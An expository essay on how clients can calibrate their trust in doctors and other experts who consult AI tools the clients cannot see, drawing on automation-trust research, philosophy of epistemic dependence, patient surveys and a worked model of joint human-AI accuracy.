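# Calibrated trust in experts who use AI tools their clients cannot see

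## The client, the expert and the unseen tool

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the trusted person or machine can do. The idea comes from research on automation, in which engineers and psychologists asked whether pilots, ships' crews and factory operators trusted their machines too much or too little. Professional advice now raises a similar question, because doctors, lawyers and academic advisers consult AI systems before they tell people what to do. The people they advise usually have no contact with the system and cannot watch it work, question it or test it, so they have to rely on the professional.

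Suppose a man goes to his family doctor with a swollen, painful calf. The doctor suspects a strained muscle, but before saying so, she types her findings into an AI tool, which puts deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, at the top of its list. She weighs that answer against what she found when she examined him. The man hears only her conclusion about what is wrong and what to do about it.

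The patient is the *client*, who relies on the guidance and does not operate the AI. Students, litigants and customers can also be clients. The doctor is the *expert*, who gives the guidance. The AI system is the *tool*, whether she consults it when she chooses or it monitors her work and raises alerts unasked. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a law article, describes a change from a two-party relation to a "doctor + AI – patient" structure. It argues that this change undermines the single source of authority on which the doctor's traditional duty to inform the patient rested.

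The calf is invented, but the situation is common. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports on 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who use one AI tool, OpenEvidence. They sent it 270 million queries in two and a half years, 13.9% of them about diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of 1,692 physicians said they use AI in their work, double the share in 2023. Much of that use is reading and paperwork. According to the association's article on the survey, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, 39% of physicians use AI to summarize research and standards of care, and 17% use it to help with diagnosis.

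### Trust, reliance and epistemic dependence

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or someone acting on the person's behalf, so the definition fits the doctor, the tool, and the two together. The man with the calf problem faces uncertainty because he cannot tell a strain from a clot, and he is vulnerable because an untreated clot can travel to his lungs.

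*Reliance* is what he then does, whether that is resting the leg at home or taking the blood thinners. Lee and See distinguish trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour, because trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Beliefs shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action only if circumstances allow. A patient who trusts his doctor completely may miss the scan because he cannot leave work, and one with serious doubts may take the tablets because there is no other doctor in town. A researcher who observes only whether patients take their tablets therefore learns little about their trust.

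The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives the standard account of why a client cannot simply check what an expert tells him. A layperson often has no evidence for a belief, yet has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson has not made the inquiry, may lack the training to make it, cannot assess the evidence the expert gathered, and may not even understand how that evidence supports the conclusion. Epistemic dependence is this need to rely on someone else's knowledge without being able to check it. It extends to the expert's credentials. Hardwig observes that a patient who suspects his doctor of incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. He can ask other doctors, but then he depends on them.

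Hardwig thought such dependence rational, provided that the chain of reliance ends with a person who holds the evidence. He had human experts in mind, and a tool makes the end of the chain harder to find. The family doctor has examined the leg and knows how clots present, so she can judge whether the tool's answer makes sense. If her question were about a rare eye disorder instead, she might depend on the tool much as her patient depends on her, and he would have no way to notice the difference. According to Harvard Medical School, clinicians often ask the tool about treatment in areas outside their own specialty.

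A patient's trust in a doctor may not match how trustworthy the doctor and her AI tool are. The patient may trust a warm doctor who copies out whatever the software returns, and lose trust in a brusque one who catches most of its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise points out that questionnaires record perceived trust, and that respondents may misjudge how trustworthy the system is.

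Clients also tend to trust the human expert rather than the tool. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues surveyed 51 patients at a Belgian hospital and interviewed others there in depth. About 86% of those surveyed trusted healthcare institutions, and roughly half had little or no familiarity with AI. The patients interviewed trusted the physician rather than the system, and wanted a physician to be accountable for the result. The sample was small and came from a single hospital. The patients' attitude is reasonable if the physician catches the tool's errors, but they cannot see whether that happens.

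### Three degrees of invisibility

How much the client can see of the tool varies, and with it what his trust could possibly respond to.

In *hidden use*, the client does not know that the expert used AI. The man hears that he has a clot, and nothing in the conversation suggests that software was involved. This can happen without anyone meaning to deceive him. Many participants in the cardiac care study *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (2025) thought openness essential, but some believed that patients would not need to hear about AI once it was a routine part of care. One developer compared it to a book or the internet, which doctors also consult without saying so. Sometimes the employer does not know either. Doctors who spoke to CNN's Michal Ruprecht for *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (2026) said that many of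 their colleagues use chatbots without authorisation, a practice known as shadow AI.

Many American patients do not know whether AI has been used in their care. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Only 16% said that a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% said that none had, and 46% did not know. AARP, the American organisation for older people, found in 2026 that 9% of adults aged 50 and over had ever been told by a provider that AI was part of their care. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80% of physicians who use AI, since a doctor who has software summarise journal articles may never have applied it to a particular patient's case. Even so, some of the people who answered "no" to Pew are very likely mistaken.

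In *disclosed use* the client knows that the expert used AI but sees neither its output nor what the expert did with it. A doctor mentions that she ran the case through an AI system and moves on. Her patient does not learn that she first suspected a strain, that the tool suggested a clot, or which diagnosis she chose. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) put people in this position in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. In two experiments, with 489 and 570 participants in Germany, people imagined being the patient in four eye consultations. Those in the AI conditions read that software had highlighted features in the retinal images and, in some conditions, had also suggested a diagnosis. The researchers deliberately left out what the software had found and whether it agreed with the doctor. Real disclosure seems to leave people about as poorly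 informed. Among people who told Pew Research Center that a provider had used AI in their care, 32% said they understood its use not too well or not at all, while 22% said they understood it very or extremely well.

In *witnessed use*, the client sees the tool intervene but cannot judge whether it was right. For example, an alert appears on a doctor's screen, she reads it aloud, and she changes her diagnosis from a strain to a clot. The patient learns far more from this than from a bare mention of AI, but the event is ambiguous. His doctor may be careful and have a good safety net, she may be prone to missing clots, or she may drop a correct diagnosis when a machine contradicts her.

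Two experiments from Colorado State University reproduce this arrangement. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 157 people played students who were planning a semester with an adviser and could not check the schedule themselves. In some versions, the student chose an invalid course, the adviser overlooked the problem, and an AI assistant caught it. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical setting close to the example of the calf. In that study, 166 people imagined themselves as patients and watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for deep vein thrombosis, with or without an AI system that checked the work. The AI gave correct help in both studies, though participants could not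 verify that. Direct tests of this kind are rare, and before the scan study the team knew of only their own advising study.

Most experiments study AI use that is disclosed or witnessed, partly because hidden use cannot affect trust by itself. A participant who hears nothing about AI has the same information as one whose doctor used none. Hidden use can, however, change the quality of the advice without changing the client's trust. Researchers know about hidden use mainly from surveys and from cases that came to light, such as that of the therapy clients in Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*, who found out that their therapists were using ChatGPT. Both sources are limited, because survey respondents cannot report what they never noticed, and clients who have found out are reacting to the discovery, often more to the secrecy than to any fault in the advice.

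### Why findings about users do not carry over directly

In studies of trust in AI, the person who trusts the system usually also operates it. Lee and See open with examples of this. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. All these people could see the machine and could have changed how they used it.

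Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In the basic laboratory set-up, a participant receives a recommendation from the AI and makes the final decision. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, under-reliance means rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance requires telling right recommendations from wrong ones case by case. Most of these studies used novices, who may have known as little about the subject as any client does, but who could see the AI's recommendation for themselves.

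If the tool diagnoses a clot in the man's calf and the doctor overrules it, he can neither accept nor reject that diagnosis, because he never hears it. He also has very little experience to learn from. A doctor who puts a hundred cases to the tool may begin to notice where it goes wrong. Her patient has only his own case to judge by, and if he has a strain, it may well heal whether or not the advice was right. The research on people who use AI tools therefore applies fairly directly to the doctor, but only indirectly to her patient. The right standard for his trust is *joint competence*, how often the doctor and the tool together reach the right answer, given what she does with its advice, rather than the tool's accuracy.

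### Overtrust and distrust

Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability *overtrust* and trust that falls short of it *distrust*. These meanings are narrower than the everyday ones. A patient who has little faith in a bad doctor does not show distrust in this sense, because the patient's trust roughly matches the doctor's ability.

Suppose the doctor had suspected a clot from the start but deferred to the tool's diagnosis of a strain. Her patient, who thinks highly of her, goes home reassured. When the leg gets worse, he waits because she told him recovery would take time, and the clot reaches his lungs. A more doubtful patient might have asked for a scan or come back sooner.

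Something like this may already have happened in surgery. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News, describes reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about a navigation system for sinus surgery to which the manufacturer had added AI. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside the patient's head. The reports are unconfirmed, and an injury during an operation with the device does not prove that the software caused it. If they are accurate, those patients trusted a surgeon and a machine that were less reliable together than they appeared.

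Distrust does harm when the advice is good. Suppose the doctor, using the tool, correctly finds a clot and prescribes blood thinners. If the patient learns that "a chatbot" had a part in the diagnosis, he might leave the tablets in the drawer, or spend a week looking for a second opinion while the clot is still there. Schaffernak and colleagues note that patients who doubt a diagnosis may delay care, add to the load on health services by seeking further opinions, or go without necessary treatment. Relying on his own judgement is not safe either. Hardwig argued that a patient faced with conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem, because a lesser expert's opinion will still be better than his.

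A general warning about AI in medicine would help the first patient but hurt the second. For the same reason, we can't tell whether it is good or bad that people trust doctors less when they hear about AI unless we know how good the doctors and their tools were. A harder question is whether the client's trust rises and falls with the combined competence of the expert and the tool. For example, would the man with the swollen calf trust his doctor less if her clinic switched to a worse tool, and more if she became better at catching its mistakes?

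## Performance, process and purpose applied to an expert with a tool

Whether the man's trust should change when the clinic changes its tool depends on what his trust is based on. Lee and See's influential account of trust covers the kinds of information that support it, how closely it can follow capability, and how people form it from that information. Each part needs some adjustment for a patient who never sees the tool.

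### Three bases of trust

*Performance* is what an agent achieves and has achieved, and how reliably. *Process* is how the agent works. For a machine, that means whether its algorithms suit the situation, and for a person, whether they act consistently on principles that others find acceptable. *Purpose* is why the agent is there. For a machine, that means whether people use it for what its designers intended, and for a person, whether they mean well towards whoever trusts them. For the family doctor, performance is how often she is right about swollen legs, process is how she examines and reasons, and purpose is whether she puts the man's health before the clinic's targets.

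The three labels come from a 1992 experiment by Lee and Neville Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in it on three scales. Changes in how well the plant ran showed up most in the performance ratings, while the presence or absence of a fault had its largest effect on the process ratings. The participants evidently did not treat the three scales as measuring the same thing.

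The distinctions are older. In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber separated the expectation that people will do their jobs competently from the expectation that they will put others' interests before their own. Lee and See place his "competence" under performance, his "persistence" under process and his "fiduciary responsibility" under purpose. The closest match is Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which bases trust on ability (skill in the relevant field), integrity (keeping to principles the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (having motives in line with that person's).

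Lee and See sort fourteen earlier lists this way, including some from research on couples, managers and factory workers. The sorting is a little rough. For instance, their definition of performance includes predictability, but they class it as process when it appears in a list from 1967.

Some researchers thought that the bases of trust came in a fixed order. In a study of couples, trust rested first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, and the psychologist Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. But when Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what the automation was for, faith came first. Lee and See conclude that people build trust from whichever kind of information they have. A patient with a new doctor also starts with purpose, since he knows what doctors are for before he has seen this one work.

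### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Calibration*, the match between trust and capability, predates Lee and See's work. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) trace the idea from Muir's 1987 model to Lee and Moray's 1994 definition. Lee and See added two measures because trust can be at the right level on average and still be of little use.

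One is *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose that three clinics correctly diagnose a swollen calf 70, 80 and 90 times in 100, and that patients at all three expect 80. Trust at the middle clinic is perfectly calibrated. Patients at the worst clinic overtrust it and patients at the best distrust it, in Lee and See's sense of the words. Resolution is zero because patients trust all three clinics equally, despite the 20-point range in capability.

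The other is *specificity*. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust follows the capability of particular parts of a system rather than attaching to the whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes from moment to moment or from one situation to the next, rather than only the long-run average.

Operators' trust can show a good deal of both kinds of specificity. In Lee and Moray's experiment, and in a later one by Muir and Moray, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then gradually recovered, a pattern that Lee and Moray found a first-order differential equation could describe. The simplest equation of that kind is dT/dt = (T\* − T)/τ, where T is the present level of trust, T\* is the level at which it would settle, and τ is a time constant.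 A smaller τ means that trust adjusts sooner to a change in the machine, and so has higher temporal specificity. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation.

### Analytic, analogical and affective routes

Lee and See describe three ways information leads to trust. When trust is *analytic*, a person weighs what they know about someone else's competence, motives and constraints, and estimates what they themselves stand to gain or lose. Lee and See think this is a useful guide to how much trust is appropriate, but they doubt it describes how people come to trust.

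The *analogical* route takes less effort. A person goes by rules, roles, reputation or gossip to put the agent in a category and give it the trust that category usually deserves. Gossip can have an effect even when it is false. In one experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms happened counteracted this.

On the *affective* route, trust comes from feeling, and Lee and See hold that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. Some of their evidence concerns surface features. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a street address and photographs of the organisation. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so.

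The man with the calf problem has little to analyse. He can categorise the woman in front of him as a doctor, and he can notice that she listened and took her time examining his leg, but he learns little from this about the software she uses.

### The doctor, the tool and the two together

He could place his trust in the doctor, the tool or the two together. In their ultrasound study, Kim and colleagues asked separately about trust in the technician, the AI and the human-AI team, and divided the technician's trustworthiness into expertise, integrity and benevolence. In the advising study, Kim and colleagues expected an adviser's performance to inform judgements of expertise, and thought that AI oversight might affect judgements of integrity and benevolence. For example, a student who sees that AI checks an adviser's work might think her more conscientious.

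Trust in the pair includes trust in the doctor, trust in the tool, and a judgement about how she uses it. Lee and See call this last part *meta trust*, one person's trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. They had in mind groups who run a machine together, and called the subject unexplored. The term also fits the patient well, since he needs to trust that his doctor believes the tool when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong.

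The table sets out what the client would need to know on each basis, and what he can observe.

| Basis | The expert | The tool | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | *Needs:* how often she is right, without the tool, about cases like his. *Can observe:* her advice, sometimes how it turned out, and her reputation. | *Needs:* how often it is right about patients like him. *Can observe:* nothing in hidden or merely disclosed use, and an alert or two in witnessed use. | *Needs:* how often her final advice is right, after she has accepted or rejected the tool's answer. *Can observe:* one piece of advice and perhaps one outcome. |
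| Process | *Needs:* how she examines, reasons and checks. *Can observe:* the examination, her questions and whatever reasons she gives. | *Needs:* what information it works from and where it tends to fail. *Can observe:* at most its name. | *Needs:* whether she formed her own view first, and how she settles disagreements with the tool. *Can observe:* nothing in hidden use, and in witnessed use that she changed her mind. |
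| Purpose | *Needs:* whether she puts his interests first. *Can observe:* her manner, her professional duties and any conflict of interest she declares. | *Needs:* what its makers built it for, and whether she is using it for that. *Can observe:* the makers' public claims, if he knows its name. | *Needs:* whether the clinic brought it in for better care, speed or savings. *Can observe:* whatever the clinic tells him. |

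Most of what he can observe is in the first column, so he will tend to base his trust on that. Patients also think about the last row. Some of those interviewed for *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* worried that hospitals might prefer AI decision support for economic reasons, or that their treatment data might reach unauthorised third parties. Others expected it to relieve overworked staff and help train new ones. Any of these may be true of a particular hospital, and a consultation gives the patient little chance to find out.

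### What one outcome cannot show

Suppose the man has a clot and his doctor tells him so. Her first judgment may have matched the tool's result, she may have suspected a strain and changed her mind because of the tool, or the tool may have suggested a strain and she overruled it. If she wrongly tells him he has a strain, she and the tool may both have missed the clot, she may have given up a correct suspicion because of the tool's result, or she may have dismissed a correct result. When her use of the tool is hidden, he hears the diagnosis and may find out later whether it was right, but he cannot tell which of the three sequences led to it.

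Whether the tool corrected the doctor's mistake or she corrected the tool's matters for the patient's next visit. In the first case, he has reason to worry on a day when the system is down. In the second, he should worry more about a colleague who accepts whatever the tool returns. An operator in Lee and Moray's plant could blame the controller that had failed. The patient's trust lacks this functional specificity because he can only raise or lower his trust in the doctor and tool together, and when the tool's use is hidden, he does not even know that a tool is involved.

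Temporal specificity also falls. The clinic can replace the tool between two of the patient's visits, and since the doctor looks and sounds the same, the patient's trust doesn't change.

The patient would also need to know whether the tool works for people like him. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, argue that radiologists' mistakes come from their own fatigue and blind spots, and are largely unrelated from one patient to the next. A model's mistakes, they argue, affect whole groups that were scarce in its training data, at every hospital that uses it. This contrast seems overstated, since doctors who trained together can share blind spots, but the problem with models is real. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. A patient could not have learned this from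 good experiences with his own doctor.

Hidden tools also interfere with inference. According to Lee and See, people infer one basis of trust from another. They infer how an agent works from its performance, or what its designer wanted from how it works. They also infer a likely process from a known purpose, and expected results from that process. Trust that rests on several bases is fairly stable, while trust that rests on one is easily lost. Trust also suffers when the bases conflict, as when a manager's conduct contradicts his stated intentions.

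A patient whose doctor has been right before will naturally infer that she examines carefully and reasons well. This is sensible if her own reasoning produced the answers. But if she has been typing her findings into software and reading out the first result, her record is evidence about the software, and the patient has credited her with a skill she may not have. After watching a thorough examination, he can make the opposite mistake of expecting an equally sound diagnosis, when she may have replaced her own conclusion with the software's.

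Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues that shows how much this hidden step can vary. The researchers observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of one teaching hospital, where the AI's readings regularly differed from the radiologists' own. In one department, which read chest scans, the radiologists investigated the differences by scrolling through neighbouring slices, adjusting the contrast and comparing earlier images. In the other two, they accepted or dismissed the AI's reading without examining it. A patient who received a report from any of the three could not have known whether it came from a department that investigated the differences.

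How a doctor reaches her answers matters to a patient because he has a handful of cases at most by which to judge them. With a record of several hundred similar cases, it would matter much less, because he could judge the doctor and her tool together by their results. He wants to know about the next case, and past results are a guide to it only if the process behind them stays the same. He cannot see whether it does.

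### Reputation, role and licence

People have always had to trust experts whose work they could not follow, and much of that trust is secondhand. Lee and See point out that reputation, gossip and formal roles affect people's trust in those they have never met. Citing Kramer's *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999), they give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about the individual.

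Patients reason in the same way. Those in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* said they trusted doctors for their years of study and practical experience, and trusted beginners less. One patient used the word "newbie", and another spoke of someone who had done around 800 colonoscopies. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports interviews with patients at a hospital that used AI in diagnosis. One man had had hernia, knee and shoulder surgery at three other institutions, and thought the staff at this hospital very skilful too. The researchers concluded that such good experiences seemed to carry over to the technology. Koshmanova and colleagues found similar conditions in Belgium, where 90.2% of the surveyed patients rated their past care as good or very good and 68.6% reported no previous use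 of AI in diagnosis. Most of these patients had therefore formed their opinion of the hospital without knowingly experiencing AI there.

Having done 800 colonoscopies may be a weaker guarantee of a doctor's skill than it once was. In an observational study that Hanhart and Zohar cite, doctors who had been working with AI-assisted colonoscopy found precancerous growths in 22.4% of their unassisted procedures, compared with 28.4% before they had the AI. Other changes over the period could explain the fall, and a later trial found no such drop after researchers withdrew the system. Still, a patient who hears how many procedures a doctor has done learns about the doctor's experience, but not about what the doctor has come to depend on.

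A medical licence is at present very weak evidence that a doctor can use AI well. Hanhart and Zohar, who write mainly about eye medicine, report that no validated framework defines the skills trainee specialists need for diagnostic AI, and that accreditation standards do not cover them. In a national survey of ophthalmologists and residents, more than three quarters supported structured teaching on AI, but fewer than one in six felt prepared for AI. Doctors who qualified before these tools existed cannot have shown in their exams that they know when to overrule one.

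One answer is that a licence never required doctors to understand everything they use. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, includes the argument that doctors gave aspirin successfully long before anyone knew how it worked. This argument is fair but incomplete. Hanhart and Zohar also compare diagnostic algorithms to drugs, but draw a different lesson. A doctor who prescribes a drug need not know how to synthesise it, but she must know what it is for, who should not take it and what harm it can do. They want doctors to know the same about a diagnostic algorithm, including which patients its makers tested it on.

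The doctor can lose her licence, which makes her answerable and gives her a reason to check the tool. Professional accountability was one of the main themes in the prostate cancer interviews. The patient can therefore take the licence as some evidence of purpose and of her general medical competence, but he can learn very little from it about how she and the tool work together.

A patient might also rely on a regulator's approval of the tool. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review. In its main trial it detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The trial deliberately recruited extra people likely to have the disease, and an all-clear is more reliable where the disease is rarer. At those accuracy rates, about 45 of every 1,000 all-clears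 are wrong if 25 in 100 patients have the disease, and about 7 are wrong if 5 in 100 have it. A rate for similar patients is good evidence about one of them when nobody knows anything more specific, and doctors prescribe drugs on that basis every day, although Hanhart and Zohar are strictly right that a population figure entails nothing about whether the tool has classified a particular patient correctly. The approval doesn't establish whether this patient resembles those in the trial, and he depends on his doctor to know that.

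### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would object to the middle column of the table, or at least to its bottom cell, because a machine has no intentions towards anyone. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) distinguishes trust from reliance with two cases. A burglar has noticed that a homeowner leaves at nine every Monday, and relies on her to do so again. A man in chronic pain goes to the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years, confident that she will help. Both rely on someone, but it would be odd to say the burglar trusts the homeowner.

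Philosophers explain the difference in various ways. For Russell Hardin, trust requires a belief that the other person takes your interests into account because they are yours. Annette Baier and Karen Jones base trust on goodwill, while others say that trusting people means holding that they *ought* to do what we rely on them to do and deserve blame if they don't. Software has no motives, and it makes little sense to blame it for a missed diagnosis. Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but can be neither trusted nor trustworthy. He thinks little would change if doctors used it like a stethoscope, because patients would still trust the doctor's judgement. But if AI outperforms doctors, they will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will depend on something that cannot reciprocate their trust.

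Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that on at least one account, Mark Coeckelbergh's, an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe that it will do what they expect of it. Even if that account fails, he argues, patients mostly care whether the tool is accurate and consistent. He compares complaining that it is not trustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports car does not love you back. He also denies that trust creates obligations by itself. He gives the case of a patient who trusts his doctor to hide a life-saving transfusion from his wife, where it is hard to believe that this trust alone obliges the doctor to keep quiet.

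Hanhart and Zohar take a middle position. They borrow a definition from Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing one's checks on whatever makes it reliable. They argue that doctors should not trust the result for an individual patient in this way, and should keep their trust for the people and institutions that can answer for the tool, such as its developer, the regulator and the hospital that bought it. The definition suits doctors, who can relax their checks, but it fits patients badly because they have none to relax. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) are wary of the effort to make the public trust medical AI, which they think distracts from the laws and regulation that would make it safe to rely on.

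Much of this dispute matters less for the client than for the doctor. When the tool is hidden from him, the client has no attitude towards it. He trusts the doctor, who has motives and obligations, and how often she is right does not depend on whether she is entitled to "trust" her software or only to rely on it. Lee and See had already conceded, in discussing purpose, that automation has no intentions of its own and reflects those of its designers. The bottom cell of the middle column is therefore about the people who built the tool and about the doctor, who may be using a general chatbot for something its makers never intended.

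However, Hatherley's worry about deference still applies. A doctor who passes on the tool's answer without examining it may still wish her patient well, but her goodwill no longer protects him from the tool's mistakes.

### Trust that matches by accident

Patients at the middle clinic in the earlier example expected the right diagnosis 80 times in 100 and got it that often. But they would have expected 80 at any clinic, so the match was luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call a system trustworthy if it can keep to a "contract", meaning something stated that people count on it to do, such as making correct predictions. Trust in the system is *warranted* only if that trustworthiness causes the trust.

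Their example is an AI system with an attractive interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts the system because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model were damaged, so that trust is unwarranted even while the model works well. Likewise, a patient's trust in a clinic is unwarranted if it is based on an expensive waiting room, even if the care is good.

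They propose a test in three steps: measure people's trust, change how good the system is, and measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far it was warranted. The clinic's switch to a worse tool is a change of this kind. If the tool were hidden from the man, he would notice nothing at first, so his trust would not change. To that extent his trust is unwarranted, even if its level happens to be right.

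Jacovi and colleagues say that their definition does not apply to trust between people, which complicates using the test here. They say sociologists call trust in a person justified if the person did not betray it. But someone able and willing to keep a promise may catch a cold and break it, and it is then hard to say whether they were trustworthy. This difficulty is mainly about intention, luck and blame. A researcher interested only in accuracy can still vary how often an expert and a tool give the right advice, and see whether clients' trust changes accordingly.

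A worse tool can lower clients' trust even if they cannot detect the change themselves. This answers a second objection to the test, that it is too demanding for clients who never see the software. Jacovi and colleagues allow for *extrinsic* trust, which rests on evidence of good results rather than on understanding the reasoning, as when people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. They also allow experts to vouch for an AI to people who cannot judge it, and note that whether the expert deserves trust is then a question about a person. If the clinic audited its diagnoses and published the results, a worse tool would eventually lower its patients' trust, and a doctor who noticed more mistakes might warn them sooner. If nobody audits the diagnoses or warns patients, their trust does not depend on how good the tool is.

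Researchers have seldom tested for calibrated trust outside the laboratory, even among people who deal with automated systems directly. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that compared people's trust in a system with what it could do. They found 96, all conducted online or in laboratories. They excluded studies that showed only that trust rose or fell, for instance after an explanation, because they could not tell whether the change was an improvement without knowing how good the system was. A client's trust has to be compared with the joint competence of the expert and the tool, which cannot be worked out from their separate accuracies alone.

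## How good the expert and the tool are together

The man with the swollen calf should match his trust to how competent his doctor and the tool are together. That depends on how accurate each is separately and on what the doctor does when they disagree.

### Working out joint accuracy

In the simplest case, the doctor only has to decide whether there is a clot. Without help, she is right in a share *h* of cases, and the tool is right in a share *a*. When they disagree, she takes the tool's answer with probability *p* if it is right and *q* if it is wrong, and otherwise keeps her own. We assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the tool is just as accurate on the cases she gets wrong as on the others.

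Every patient then falls into one of four groups. In a share *ha* of cases both are right, and so is her advice. In *h*(1 − *a*) only she is right, and the patient hears the right answer if she rejects the tool's, which has probability 1 − *q*. In (1 − *h*)*a* only the tool is right, and the patient needs her to accept its answer, which has probability *p*. In the remaining cases both are wrong. With only two possible answers they must then agree, so nothing prompts her to think again. Adding up the right answers gives:

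joint accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − q) + (1 − h)ap

Suppose *h* is 0.80 and *a* is 0.90. Four doctors are equally good on their own, have the same tool, and see 1,000 patients each. The table shows how many of each doctor's patients get the right answer.

| Who is right at first | Patients | Discriminating doctor (p = 0.8, q = 0.2) | Always defers | Ignores the tool | Accepts mostly wrong advice (p = 0.2, q = 0.8) |
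|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the doctor | 80 | 64 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| Only the tool | 180 | 144 | 180 | 0 | 36 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right final advice** | **1,000** | **928** | **900** | **800** | **772** |

The discriminating doctor scores 0.928, higher than either she or the tool would score alone. The doctor who accepts mostly wrong advice scores 0.772, and her patients would be better off if she worked without the tool, even though it is more accurate than she is.

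The doctor does better with the tool than alone only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes, that is, if (1 − *h*)*ap* is greater than *h*(1 − *a*)*q*. With these numbers, *p* need only be a little under half of *q*. The condition is much harder to meet on unusual cases, such as patients of a kind that was scarce in the tool's training data. If only *a* changes, falling to 0.60, *p* has to be more than two and a half times *q*. The discriminating doctor still scores 0.832, while the one who always defers drops to 0.60. A doctor with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4 scores 0.912 on routine cases but 0.768 on unusual ones, so the tool helps her with most patients but makes her less accurate on the unusual cases than she would be alone. The doctor would probably find unusual cases harder too, and if *h* also fell to 0.60, the discriminating doctor would score 0.744.

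The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a missed clot can kill a patient, while a needless scan wastes an afternoon. To account for this difference, a clinic would work out the four numbers separately for patients with clots and patients without.

Real decisions fit the formula fairly well. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong on five of them. Their counts give *h* = 0.64, *a* = 0.79, *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.14. From these values the formula predicts a joint accuracy of 64.9%, which matches the dermatologists' actual score. Much of that agreement is built in, because *p* and *q* are calculated from the same decisions. But the data do support the assumption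 that experts rarely switch between a right and a wrong answer when the AI has given them no reason to, since the dermatologists did so in only nine of 5,352 decisions.

### What a client could learn from results

Suppose a patient wants to find out from results whether his doctor is the discriminating one or the one who always defers. The usual formula for comparing two success rates, *x* and *y*, gives the number of outcomes needed from each doctor:

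n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)] ÷ (x − y)²

The constants set a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the comparison would detect a real difference four times in five. Telling 0.928 from 0.90 takes about 1,570 outcomes from each doctor, while telling 0.832 from 0.60 on unusual cases takes about 56.

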